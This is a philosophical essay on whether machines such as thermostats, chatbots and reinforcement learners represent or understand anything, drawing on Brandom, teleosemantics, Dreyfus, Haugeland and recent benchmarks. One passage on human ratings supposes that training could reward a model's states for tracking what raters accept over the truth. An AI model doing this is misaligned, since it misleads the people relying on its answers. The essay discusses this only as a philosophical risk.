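While the lamp is on, the heating starts only when the room falls below 15.5 degrees and stops once the room passes 16.5. The woman reading under the lamp gets a room about 4 degrees colder than she asked for.

Whether the thermostat has misrepresented the room depends on what its state means. The state is accurate if it means "the air at the sensor is at 22 degrees", but false if it means "the room is at 22 degrees". The wiring is the same on both readings, so we can't settle the question by examining it. If the woman had put the same device there to keep a seedling tray on the shelf at 20 degrees, it would be right to switch off, although nothing inside it would be different.

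There is clearly an error for the woman, who is cold. Whether there is also an error for the thermostat depends on what one thinks the nail lacks, and philosophers have given at least four answers.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Brandom, following Sellars, answers that a response has conceptual content if it plays a part in making claims, and in giving and asking for reasons for them. The parrot says "That's red" but doesn't treat this as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". Someone who understands the word can tell good inferences like these from bad ones in practice, even if she couldn't state a rule.

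Most such inferences depend on their subject matter rather than on logical form. In Brandom's example, someone who knows that Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton can conclude that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh because of what "west" and "east" mean. Brandom argues that nobody can have just one concept, because having a concept partly consists in connecting it with others. For the same reason, no language could consist entirely of reports. On this view, a thermostat with a thousand reliable sensors would still have no more concepts than rusting iron does, unless some of its responses counted as reasons for or against others.

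On this account the thermostat makes no mistake about the room, because it makes no claim about it. If the woman reads the display and says, "It's 22 in here," she makes a claim. A friend can object that the lamp is right beside the sensor, and she then has to defend the claim or withdraw it.

Animals are the main difficulty for Brandom's account. He describes the difference between the parrot and the observer as one between *sentience* and *sapience*, roughly between feeling and understanding. He says that, for Sellars's purposes, the difference between a responsive artefact and a feeling animal isn't essential. But a dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and tries a metre to the left seems to have been wrong about something, even though it doesn't give or ask for reasons. Even parrots can do more than the example suggests. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could say whether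 two unfamiliar objects shared a colour, a shape or a material. Brandom's account seems better as a theory of concepts than as a theory of everything that can be about something.

It also gives an awkward result for chatbots, which readily infer "coloured" from "scarlet" and can give reasons for it. A model trained only on text is almost the reverse of the parrot, since it makes the inferences but not the reports. Brandom allows that some concepts have only inferential uses, so the lack of reports doesn't immediately disqualify the model. He could also appeal to *Making It Explicit* (1994), which treats an assertion as a commitment that the speaker becomes responsible for defending, and one can doubt that a chatbot takes on any responsibility. That may be right, but the account then relies on responsibility to explain much of what inference was supposed to explain.

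### Functions and the possibility of error

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked to a state's history to explain what makes it about something. Their approach, *teleosemantics*, explains a state's content by its function. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière set out the reasoning step by step in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. But carrying information can't be enough for representation, because nature is full of such correlations. Adding that some system uses the smoke to find out about the fire helps, but it doesn't explain how a representation can be false. A state can misrepresent something only if it has a function, something it is supposed to do and can fail to do. Neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, respond to edges. Evolution kept them because their activity correlated with real edges, so detecting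 edges is their function. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can create such functions within a single life. An animal has an internal state that happens to occur when food is near. Because the state indicated food, reward strengthens the link between it and a movement, and the state comes to control that movement. In a thermostat, an engineer takes the place of reward, connecting the sensor to the switch because the sensor follows the temperature. So the thermostat can fail at its function, but that function comes from her, and the lamp produces an error only by the standard she set.

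Teleosemantics explains how a signal can be wrong, but it is less good at determining what the signal is about. A frog's tongue strikes at flies and also at BB pellets. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) retells the standard story, in which frogs whose detectors misfired too often went hungry, so selection favoured detectors that tracked flies. For Millikan, the frog's signal means food, because the systems that use the signal need food to do their job. For Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, it means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the detector responds to. A signal triggered by a pellet is therefore false on Millikan's reading but true on Neander's. The thermostat raises the same question, because its signal could mean the temperature of the room or only that of the air at the sensor.

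Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the *disjunction problem*. If a state responds to flies and sometimes to pellets, it might mean "fly" or it might mean "fly or pellet", in which case it would never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must face this problem. The state's function counts against "fly or pellet", since pellets did nothing for the frog's ancestors. But it doesn't settle whether the state means "food" or "small dark thing", because the two mostly occurred together in the ancestral pond.

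### Beliefs as useful descriptions

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. In a 1976 draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to thermostats is straightforward because we know how they work, but the practice is most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. In the version he published in 1979, the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, so the lamp would give it a false belief.

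McCarthy compares working out a machine's beliefs with breaking a cipher. The codebreaker guesses at the cipher and the message together until they fit. She can't prove her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two, except for very short messages. The comparison weakens his thermostat example, because a thermostat's behavior is like a very short message. "The room is too hot", "the sensor is too hot" and "the boiler should stop" all fit everything it does. A machine that did more could be interpreted in fewer ways.

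Daniel Dennett's main point about thermostats is similar. *True Believers* (1981) describes the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Treating a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the world predicts only that it will stay put, which we already knew. Dennett then imagines giving a thermostat eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear them say they are cold, and enough geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg in December needs heating. Each addition rules out some interpretations of the thermostat's states, and Dennett thinks there is no particular point at which real representation begins.

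This helps with the lamp. The ordinary thermostat cannot detect that anything is wrong, because its only evidence is the temperature at the sensor. An improved one could detect the woman putting on a second jumper and compare that with the reading. We would then have a much better case for calling the original reading the thermostat's own mistake, because the thermostat could find and correct it.

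One worry is that Dennett makes belief depend on the predictor's limits. A being that could calculate the motion of every particle in a person's body would not need to attribute beliefs to that person, yet it would be odd if the person therefore had none. Dennett replies that such a being would miss a real pattern. It could predict each movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This is a good defense of the pattern's reality, but it doesn't settle whether the pattern means anything to the thing that displays it.

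### Original and derived intentionality

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced the Chinese room, John Searle criticizes McCarthy's claim that a thermostat can have beliefs. Real beliefs, he argues, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or hesitant, and he finds it absurd to look for any of this in a piece of metal on the wall. If thermostats have beliefs, he says, a science of the mind no longer has a distinct subject, because it was supposed to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

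Searle later compared three sentences. "I am thirsty" describes a state that is directed at drinking regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. This is *original* or intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" gets its meaning from how French speakers use it, so its intentionality is *derived*. "My lawn is thirsty" is only a figure of speech. For Searle, a thermostat's display has derived meaning, but the thermostat has beliefs only in the sense that the lawn has thirst, so only the woman is mistaken about the room.

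That fits most people's intuitions about thermostats, but it is hard to say what gives a state original intentionality. Searle thought that brains produce it through their particular causal powers, but he didn't identify those powers. In *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), a collection of papers from a 1991 meeting, Larry Hauser argues that Searle's objection threatens to become one about consciousness. If numerals mean something to a person and nothing to a calculator only because the person experiences them, we can check the difference only in ourselves. A test based on experience would therefore also cast doubt on whether other people think, which makes it a poor test for calculators.

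Hauser prefers Dretske's objection that the word "dog" means dogs for a speaker because dogs can cause her to use it, and that computers lack such links. But he thinks this would leave too little meaning in the books of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. The objection also fits numbers badly, since they don't cause anything, and a calculator can at least count its own key presses. William Rapaport replies that calculators may think in a weak sense, which he finds unexciting, and still not think in a stronger one. This seems fair, since Hauser shows that the usual criteria are unclear or exclude some people, but that isn't yet a reason to think that a calculator has original intentionality.

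### Can training give a detector a function?

The functional account looks the most promising for trained networks, because training is a process that keeps some internal states and discards others. A thermostat with a second sensor, on the far wall, shows how this could work. The system estimates the room's temperature as

estimate = m × (lamp-side reading) + (1 − m) × (far reading)

and m starts at 0.5. With the lamp on, the sensors read 22 and 18, so the estimate is 20. A reference thermometer in the middle of the room reads 18. If the loss is half the square of the error, its slope with respect to m is the error times the difference between the two sensors, or 2 × 4 = 8. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step lowers m from 0.5 to 0.1, and the estimate falls to 18.4. When the lamp is off, the two sensors agree, so the slope is 0 and m doesn't change.

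The far sensor gained control of the heating because its reading followed the room's temperature when the other sensor's didn't, and not because the engineer chose it. Dretske described the same kind of process in animals, and Coelho Mollo and Millière extend his account to networks with internal detectors that no engineer designed.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could be grounded without borrowing their meaning from human interpreters. *Grounding* is whatever connects symbols or internal states to the things they are about. "The Vector Grounding Problem," by Coelho Mollo and Millière, adapts Harnad's question to language models, which work with vectors, or lists of numbers. It distinguishes five notions of grounding and argues that only *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it represents, solves the problem. The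 others link representations to further representations, such as a word to a sensory image, which leaves open what connects those to the world.

The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. An internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In a post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both:

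- **Information.** People who deal with dogs and rainstorms write about them, so their text carries information about dogs and rainstorms. A model's states can pick this up, much as a reader learns about quarks from books. They concede that the model's complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference from the biological case.
- **Selection.** Developers fine-tune chatbots, training them further to give accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so training keeps internal states that carry the relevant information, and keeps them for that reason.

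Text prediction alone may be enough to make a model's states about something in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps the model predict the next move, though this suggestion is more tentative. Adding a body isn't enough. If engineers attach an already trained language model to a robot, the model's states don't become about cups merely because another part of the robot moves cups. The situation is different when training links perception, action and success, as in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, since training then keeps some states because they help the robot bring about a result.

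The argument so far is about representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether language models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would give a model states that can be wrong about something, which representational understanding requires, but wouldn't show that being wrong matters to the model.

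### Whose goal is it?

Developers choose the loss, so the standard of success may be theirs and not the system's. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on the Brains Blog post, compares a chatbot to a PID controller, a common industrial device that keeps a quantity such as temperature or speed near a target. Engineers tune the controller's settings until it behaves well. Kryszak asks why this tuning doesn't give the controller's states content if fine-tuning gives content to a chatbot's.

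Defenders of the functional account could accept that some controllers have a little content. They can also point out that a goal's origin needn't decide what a state is about. Dennett imagines someone who wants to survive for centuries frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy and avoid threats using its own judgement. The builder gave the robot its purpose, but Dennett compares this with our own case, in which genes "built" bodies that help the genes survive. If a designer's purpose makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours may be derived too, from natural selection.

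The analogy with natural selection is useful, though it doesn't settle the matter. Natural selection has no purposes from which ours could derive, while developers do have purposes from which a system's could derive. The stakes also differ between a cell and a next-word predictor. But an objection based on stakes changes the requirement, because a state can have the job of tracking the temperature, and fail at it, without the temperature mattering to the device.

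Cojocariu's objection is more specific. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to feed and flee, and he argues that it stops being convincing when systems are selected for good language. A frog that strikes at a pellet doesn't get fed, but a model that gives a false answer gets a low score only if a human rater recognises the answer as false, so the model's connection to the world comes through the rater. Cojocariu thinks real grounding lies in the encounters a creature has before it has words, such as a cat chasing a mouse.

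This is right about much of fine-tuning, but not all of it. When training rewards a model for writing a program that passes a set of tests, the reward depends on what the program does, not on a rater's opinion of it. People still wrote the tests, but a frog's food supply also affects its nervous system through intermediate steps, so Cojocariu needs to explain why a human intermediate step prevents a state from being about the world. His appeal to lived encounter explains this only to readers who already think that grounding has to be an experience.

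### Does the detector track the right thing?

The two-sensor thermostat learned to follow the room's temperature because the reference thermometer was in the middle of the room. If the thermometer had been by the lamp, it would have read 22. The first error would have been −2 and the slope −8, and m would have risen to 0.9. Training would have worked just as smoothly but favoured the wrong sensor.

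Human ratings carry a similar risk. If raters share a false belief, training rewards the model for repeating it. An internal state that tracks what raters will accept could then earn more reward than one that tracks the truth. Even when raters are right, the two states may be hard to tell apart.

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals, where they did significantly worse in three of five comparisons. Networks could also identify the hospital system an image came from with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. The hospital was a useful clue to pneumonia, because about 34 per cent of one hospital's images showed the disease, compared with only about 1 per cent of the others'. Suppose an internal state responds to a marking found only on images from the hospital with the higher rate. If that state contributes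 to a diagnosis of pneumonia in a healthy patient, then on Millikan's approach it seems to have misrepresented the patient, while on Neander's it seems to have correctly detected the marking.

Proxies therefore show that a network's states may be about something other than what its developers had in mind, not that they are about nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and suggest that a model's contents might be partly or fully "alien", dividing the world in ways that match no human concept. But if we can reinterpret every apparent mistake as an accurate report of some alien property, the disjunction problem returns and nothing the model does counts as an error.

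One way to limit such reinterpretation is to test cases where the candidates would produce different behavior. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) proposes that a system with usable content should keep tracking it even when the statistics of the training text favor a different response. For instance, "A and B" is logically equivalent to "B and A", even if one order is much more common in print. The paper cites work from 2024 in which language models' answers changed with wording and order in ways that followed the statistics. Such a result is evidence that a particular model doesn't grasp a particular inference, and newer models need new tests. It can't show that training is unable to produce a state that tracks the content.

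### The same weights by accident

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying his body and by chance turning a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy. Classical teleosemantics implies that, because Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, its brain states have no functions and aren't about anything.

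Suppose a fault in a computer's memory happens to write a file identical to the weights of a trained chatbot. A chatbot run from that file would give the same answers as the trained one, by the same internal steps. But according to the functional account, only the trained chatbot could have states about dogs.

Some defenders accept this. A piece of paper that matched a banknote by chance wouldn't be money, because being money depends on where the note came from. But we also want content to help explain what a system does now. If an internal state leads the trained chatbot to a correct answer about dogs, the matching state leads the accidental one to the same answer. History explains why the state is there, but not how either chatbot works.

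Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), loosens the requirement by letting functions come from contributions to a system's own persistence, as well as from evolution and learning. The accidental chatbot might then start without functions and gain some if a company kept it running because its answers were right. The twins would no longer have to differ permanently, but content could depend on a company's later decisions, which many people will think are the wrong sort of fact to determine it.

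No actual chatbot is in this position. When a company copies a chatbot's weights to a thousand servers, each copy descends from the trained original, so it is natural to say that the copies inherit its functions. But if content depends on history, examining a finished network can reveal what a state responds to and what it causes, but not whether it has the function of tracking anything. To determine that, researchers also need to know why training kept the state. They are better placed to find out than biologists who study frogs, because they can save the weights at each stage, change the data or the loss, and run the training again.

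## A blocks program and a restaurant story: relevance and having something at stake

A thermostat's designer decides in advance that only temperature matters. But for someone following a story or a conversation, almost any fact could turn out to matter, though few do. Early AI researchers avoided this problem by choosing domains so small that a programmer could write down everything that might matter. The best-known result is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970 and described in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972).

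SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot arm above a simulated table with blocks, pyramids and a box, and its users typed in ordinary English. In Winograd's sample conversation, the user first tells it to pick up a big red block, and the program prints "OK". There are several pyramids, so when the user tells it to grasp "the pyramid", it prints that it doesn't understand which one the user means. The user then asks it to find a block taller than the one in its hand and put it into the box. "It" could refer to either block, so the program prints which one it assumes the user means.

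The first "OK" took several steps:

1. A parser splits the sentence into a verb, "pick up", and a noun phrase, "a big red block".
2. Routines for the meanings of the words turn the noun phrase into a small search program, which looks for an object that is a block, is red and is big.
3. The search runs through a database that lists the type, colour, size and position of everything on the table.
4. The procedure for picking something up requires that nothing is on top of it. A green block is on the red one, so the program sets itself a subgoal, finds a free space and moves the green block there.
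5. The arm lifts the red block, and the program updates the database and keeps a record of its goals and subgoals.

SHRDLU uses the record to answer when the user asks why it moved something. It prints the goal that the move served, and if the user keeps asking why, it eventually prints that it made the move because the user asked it to.

This is thin understanding of a very small domain. It's less clear that SHRDLU had representational understanding, because its blocks existed only in its database, so the database couldn't be wrong about them. John Haugeland makes a different complaint in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). He imagines offering SHRDLU a squirt gun in exchange for one of its blocks. The program doesn't have the word "trade", and adding a definition wouldn't help much, because trading involves giving up some things to get others you want, and nothing on SHRDLU's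 table corresponds to that.

### What did John eat?

Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and the psychologist Robert Abelson tried to put everyday knowledge into programs instead of avoiding it. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), they define a *script* as a standard sequence of events in a familiar setting. Their restaurant script has roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, food, bill), starting conditions (the customer is hungry and has money) and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving.

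Suppose a story reads, "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lobster. He paid the bill and left." The story never mentions eating. The word "restaurant" calls up the script, John fills the role of customer, and lobster fills the slot for the meal. The program matches the other sentences to the ordering and leaving scenes and assumes that the usual events in between happened. If someone asks what John ate, the program can print "lobster". It can also report that a waiter probably brought the lobster.

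Stories are usually worth telling because something unusual happens. In one from John Searle's Chinese room paper, a hamburger arrives burnt and the customer storms out without paying. A script can handle this only if a programmer anticipated bad food and wrote a branch for it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that such programs would always face questions their scripts didn't cover. He suggested asking whether the waitress was wearing clothes when she came to the table, and whether she walked forwards or backwards. People can answer immediately, though they have probably never thought about it. A programmer could add both facts to the script, but Dreyfus could then ask whether the customer put the food in his mouth or his ear. What people know about restaurants depends on what they know about bodies, money, hunger and manners, so it is hard to see when the programmer should stop adding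 to the script.

### The relevance regress

Dreyfus developed the general objection over several decades, from a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation to *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its later editions. It goes roughly like this:

1. Any situation contains indefinitely many facts, and only a few of them bear on what someone is doing.
2. A program that works by explicit rules needs a rule for picking out those few.
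3. Any such rule holds only in normal circumstances, so the program has to determine whether the present circumstances are normal.
4. If it uses another rule to determine this, that rule also holds only in normal circumstances.
5. A program that has nothing but rules therefore either never finishes or stops where its programmer chose to stop, and then goes wrong in cases the programmer didn't foresee.
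6. People usually pick out the relevant facts quickly and well, so they can't be doing it by rules alone.

For example, restaurant customers pay for their meal before they leave, unless the fire alarm goes off. If the alarm is only the weekly test, they stay and pay, unless they also smell smoke. Each of these rules is sensible but has exceptions it doesn't list.

Dreyfus draws his explanation of how people escape the regress from Heidegger and from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French phenomenologist who wrote about the body. On this account, our practised bodies already respond to what matters in a situation, so we never start with neutral facts that we then have to sort. A regular customer who sits down for lunch reaches for the menu and catches the waiter's eye without first considering the number of ceiling tiles and rejecting it as irrelevant.

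This is a strong argument against programs like Schank's but a weaker one against computers in general, because a computer can do something without consulting a rule for doing it. A processor carries out an instruction because of how its circuits work, so the regress can stop in a mechanism, much as it stops in a person's nerves and muscles. Whether a mechanism can be sensitive to enough of the situation is then a practical question. Alan Turing had also pointed out in 1950 that our failure to find complete laws for human behaviour doesn't show that none exist.

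Attention gives language models a mechanism for picking out what is relevant without a written list. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian critique of machine learning, accepts that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem that Dreyfus raised.

Dreyfus saw early on that neural networks differed from symbolic programs, and he compared the two with his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician. Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* describes two opposed visions of computing that go back to the early 1950s, one treating the computer as a manipulator of symbols and the other as a way to model the brain. They thought that networks avoid the need for explicit rules of relevance, but expected a new difficulty. Any set of examples supports many generalisations, and a network counts as intelligent by our standards only if it tends to pick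 the ones we would pick. In today's terms, it needs the right inductive bias. They argued that to generalise as we do from its own experience, a network would need to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body much like ours.

In "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian" (2007), Dreyfus discussed researchers who had taken his criticism seriously. Rodney Brooks had built robots that used no internal map and responded directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus objected that the robots responded only to fixed features, so they couldn't learn that something new was relevant. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that played a video game and picked things out by their role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", rather than their identity. Dreyfus liked this, but the program's responses were also fixed, and it learned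 nothing.

Dreyfus was more hopeful about the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell. Each smell that had mattered to the rabbit had its own pattern of activity, which changed when the smell's consequences for the rabbit changed. Learning a new smell also altered the patterns for old ones, so the patterns weren't fixed codes for chemicals. Dreyfus took this to be a physical process in which significance shapes perception from the start. But he concluded that a machine with *our* sense of relevance would need a model of our particular way of being embodied, including our pleasures, pains and cultural background, and he doubted that anyone could build one.

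### Four things a reader needs

Haugeland had already argued, without relying on the regress, that needs and desires matter. In his essay "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), which has the same title as Winograd's book, he asks what a reader has to bring to a text. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, explains that the answer consists of four *holisms*, or ways in which a part makes sense only through some larger whole.

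*Holism of intentional interpretation* applies to anything with fixed rules, such as chess. To show that an unfamiliar device plays chess, one has to identify its inputs and outputs consistently, translate the outputs into moves and then let a sceptic play against it. An output counts as a queen move only if the other outputs also make sense as moves in the same game.

*Common-sense holism* concerns the background knowledge that readers use from sentence to sentence. Haugeland's example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the bathtub. Readers choose the raincoat because they know what people do with wet clothes, and they might need any other piece of everyday knowledge for the next sentence. Haugeland calls this "real-time" holism because the relevant background changes as the reader goes along, whereas the rules of chess do not change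 during a game.

*Situation holism* concerns the whole course of events that a text describes. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, retells a folk tale that Haugeland used. Khoja sees the moon in a well, decides that it is no use to anyone down there and lowers a hook to fetch it. The hook catches on a rock, he pulls until it comes loose, and he falls on his back. From the ground he sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Readers have to keep track of both what happened and what Khoja thinks happened, although no word in the story marks the switch between them. Readers of detective novels have to do something similar, because a remark in an early chapter may mean something different once they suspect a particular character.

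In Haugeland's last kind, *existential holism*, the larger whole is the reader's own life. He argues that only someone who cares who she is, as a whole that lasts through time, can care about guilt, folly, self-respect or death, and that "only such a being can read". If a man in a story lies to his brother and can't look at him afterwards, we follow it because we know what it is to be diminished by something we did. Haugeland says that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", because they have no self that could be diminished in this way.

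The argument needs two premises. The first is that many texts make sense only through what is at stake for the people in them. This seems true, and Haugeland is right that ordinary conversation is full of such cases too. The second is that nobody can grasp what is at stake for others without having something at stake herself. This is harder to establish. Someone who has never been jealous can follow a novel about jealousy, but she has probably been afraid of losing something, so her case doesn't show that a reader with no concerns at all could follow it. When Haugeland wrote, every competent reader had concerns of their own, so nobody could test the premise on a reader who had none.

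### A prediction and a claim about what the performance is

Dreyfus and Haugeland both conflate two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is a prediction that machines without needs or care will fail wherever nobody has fixed in advance what is relevant. The second is that nothing such a machine does is understanding, however well it does it. Good performance counts against the first claim, but it doesn't refute the second.

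Dreyfus was right that the AI of the 1960s and 1970s would not soon lead to general intelligence. His record on chess was worse. He had written scornfully about the chess programs of the time, and in 1967 he lost to one called Mac Hack. He protested that he had never said computers could not play chess, and his point about everyday relevance didn't depend on chess anyway, since the game's rules determine what is relevant.

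Language was supposed to be much harder. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, based on a pair of sentences from Winograd. In one, city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. In the other, they refused it because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes who "they" refers to, and grammar doesn't help in either version. Lemelin reports that researchers who had promoted the test, including the long-standing critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, now accept that language models have beaten it. When Lemelin asked ChatGPT about the raincoat, it also gave the right answer and explained why the other reading would make the sentence confusing.

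That is some evidence against the prediction. But Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun have questioned whether the challenge measured common sense. People have also written a great deal about wet clothes and political protests, so a model could have learned what matters in these situations from writers who had needs and bodies. A better test would use a situation that nobody has written about.

### Finding the goal of an unfamiliar game

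ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a test of roughly this kind. It consists of original turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets the current picture and a short list of permitted actions, such as moving in four directions or clicking on a square. Nobody explains what the actions do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying actions and watching what happens. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player should have learned earlier.

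A small yellow bar in the corner, for example, might be a timer, a supply of energy, a picture of the target or decoration. A player who treats all four possibilities as equally serious at every step will waste a lot of moves. The benchmark penalises this by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the system takes on a level, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system solves the level in 100, it scores 1 per cent for that level. People can solve all of the environments.

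In the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. At that point Dreyfus's prediction looked fairly accurate. The foundation then reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A system could get the September score by solving every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by doing very well on some levels and failing others.

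Astra also scored 99.9 per cent that day with a different *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls what stays in its context. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and is the one to use for comparing models. The other harness used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are real, but the difference between them does not reflect progress in the model.

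The difference bears on Dreyfus's argument because context management helps with relevance by partly deciding which pieces of the past remain available. If engineers wrote rules about what to keep, some of the credit belongs to them, since they already knew what tends to matter in a long task, but the credit is mostly the model's if it writes its own summaries. But even the Standard result is far higher than one would expect if finding the relevant features of an unfamiliar setting required a human body and human needs.

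A defender of Dreyfus can reply that these games are still *micro-worlds*, his term for small domains cut off from the rest of life. Each game has few possible actions and a goal that its designer made sure players could find. Nothing outside the grid matters, whereas in a restaurant a phone call about a sick child can make the whole meal irrelevant. Developers can also train models on the public example games and similar ones. These points are true, and the prediction may still hold in open-ended settings. But it is now narrower than the prediction about human needs and bodies, and its defenders should say which open-ended tasks they expect machines to keep failing.

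### Does care transform understanding?

Someone can give up the prediction altogether and still hold that machines don't understand, as Lemelin more or less does. He thinks current language models appear to meet the standards Haugeland set for fixed rules, common sense and situations, and he finds no sign of a limit in principle on their outputs, but he still denies that they understand anything.

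His reason depends on a distinction from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On an *additive* view, a human reader and a language model share a capacity to process text, and the human adds caring to it. On a *transformative* view, caring changes the capacity itself, so the two share no separate text-processing ability. Boyle had argued something similar about perception, that it differs in kind between humans and animals because human perception belongs to a rational creature. Lemelin thinks the familiar comparison with birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but in different ways, fails for understanding.

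Lemelin supports this by linking Haugeland's holisms with time and with the structure of care. The fixed rules of a game belong to the present, common sense is inherited from the past, and following a situation means anticipating what comes next. Care also joins present, past and future, since it involves being absorbed in something, already in a world and ahead of oneself. He concludes that engineers can't build understanding by meeting the three standards one after another and adding a self at the end.

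He ultimately requires a capacity for responsibility. A biologist studying cell division has to follow the standards of her field, but she also has to be ready to admit that the field's whole framework doesn't work, even though her professional identity depends on it. Lemelin, following Haugeland's reading of Heidegger, thinks there can be things *for* someone only if they can put their way of making sense of things at risk like this. Language models have no such way of life to lose, so in his view nothing is available for them to understand.

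This is a persuasive account of what is admirable in scientists, but it seems too demanding as a condition on all understanding. A four-year-old follows the story of Khoja and laughs at the end, and it is hard to believe that her understanding depends on a capacity to abandon her framework for making sense of the world. Lemelin can answer that she has this capacity in an undeveloped form, but then he has to explain how we know that a child has it and a language model doesn't, when neither shows it.

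The transformative view has a related difficulty. If caring changes a reader's capacity at every level, we would expect it to affect what the reader does, but Lemelin's concession about outputs makes that effect hard to find. He could say that the difference lies in what reading is like for the reader, or in what a person does when her life is in crisis. Both are reasonable, but the first makes understanding depend on experience, as Searle's objection to thermostats risked doing, and the second brings back a prediction about performance.

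Haugeland qualified his own denial, writing that machines lack personality "at present". A 2023 essay in Epoché Magazine drew on him and Heidegger to argue for the opposite of Lemelin's conclusion, that developers might eventually make computers give a damn by making them more responsive to limits of time and to a complex world. Better responsiveness to limits would probably make a system more useful, but to show that the system cares, we would also need an account of when a limit becomes a limit for the system itself. The most obvious place to look for that account is in reward.

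### Is reward a stake?

Reinforcement learning usually aims at the total reward over many steps, with later rewards counting for less. The total from now on is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts as about 5.9. Many systems also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total to expect from each state, so they can tell that a position is bad before anything bad has happened.

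This looks a bit like having something to lose. A chess-playing program with a value function will give up a pawn to save its queen, and a simulated robot will avoid a cliff. Shakeri notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared emotion to a value function. Sutskever was thinking of patients with frontal brain damage who deliberate endlessly over small decisions because no option feels better than another. Shakeri sees this as an engineer's version of Heidegger's point about care, but thinks reinforcement learning copies only the function of emotion. People fear the cliff because they can die, while the program's value is "an arbitrary learned scalar".

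He adds that programs discount future rewards to keep the infinite sum finite, not because they are mortal. When an episode ends, the program resets and tries again, so it has in effect infinitely many lives. The point about resetting is good, but the one about discounting is less convincing, because the same formula also describes a mortal agent. A program with γ = 0.99 ranks its options exactly as it would if it didn't discount but had a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step, and so could expect to last about 100 steps. Whether γ represents discounting or a risk of ending depends on what happens to the program.

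There is a better mathematical reason to doubt that reward is a stake. Suppose a simulated robot can walk along a cliff edge, where it arrives early nine times out of ten and falls the other time, or take a longer path on which it always arrives late but safe. Here are two ways to reward it:

| Reward scheme | Arrives early | Arrives late | Falls | Average on the edge | Average on the long path |
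|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With punishment | +10 | +8 | −100 | −1 | +8 |
| Without punishment | +11 | +10.8 | 0 | +9.9 | +10.8 |

The second row is the first with 100 added to every outcome and the result divided by 10. The long path is better in both rows, so a robot that maximises its average reward will behave the same way in each. But falling is a disaster in the first row, while the worst outcome in the second is that the robot gets nothing. An animal that starves loses something that an animal that goes without a treat does not, and reward numbers alone can't represent that difference.

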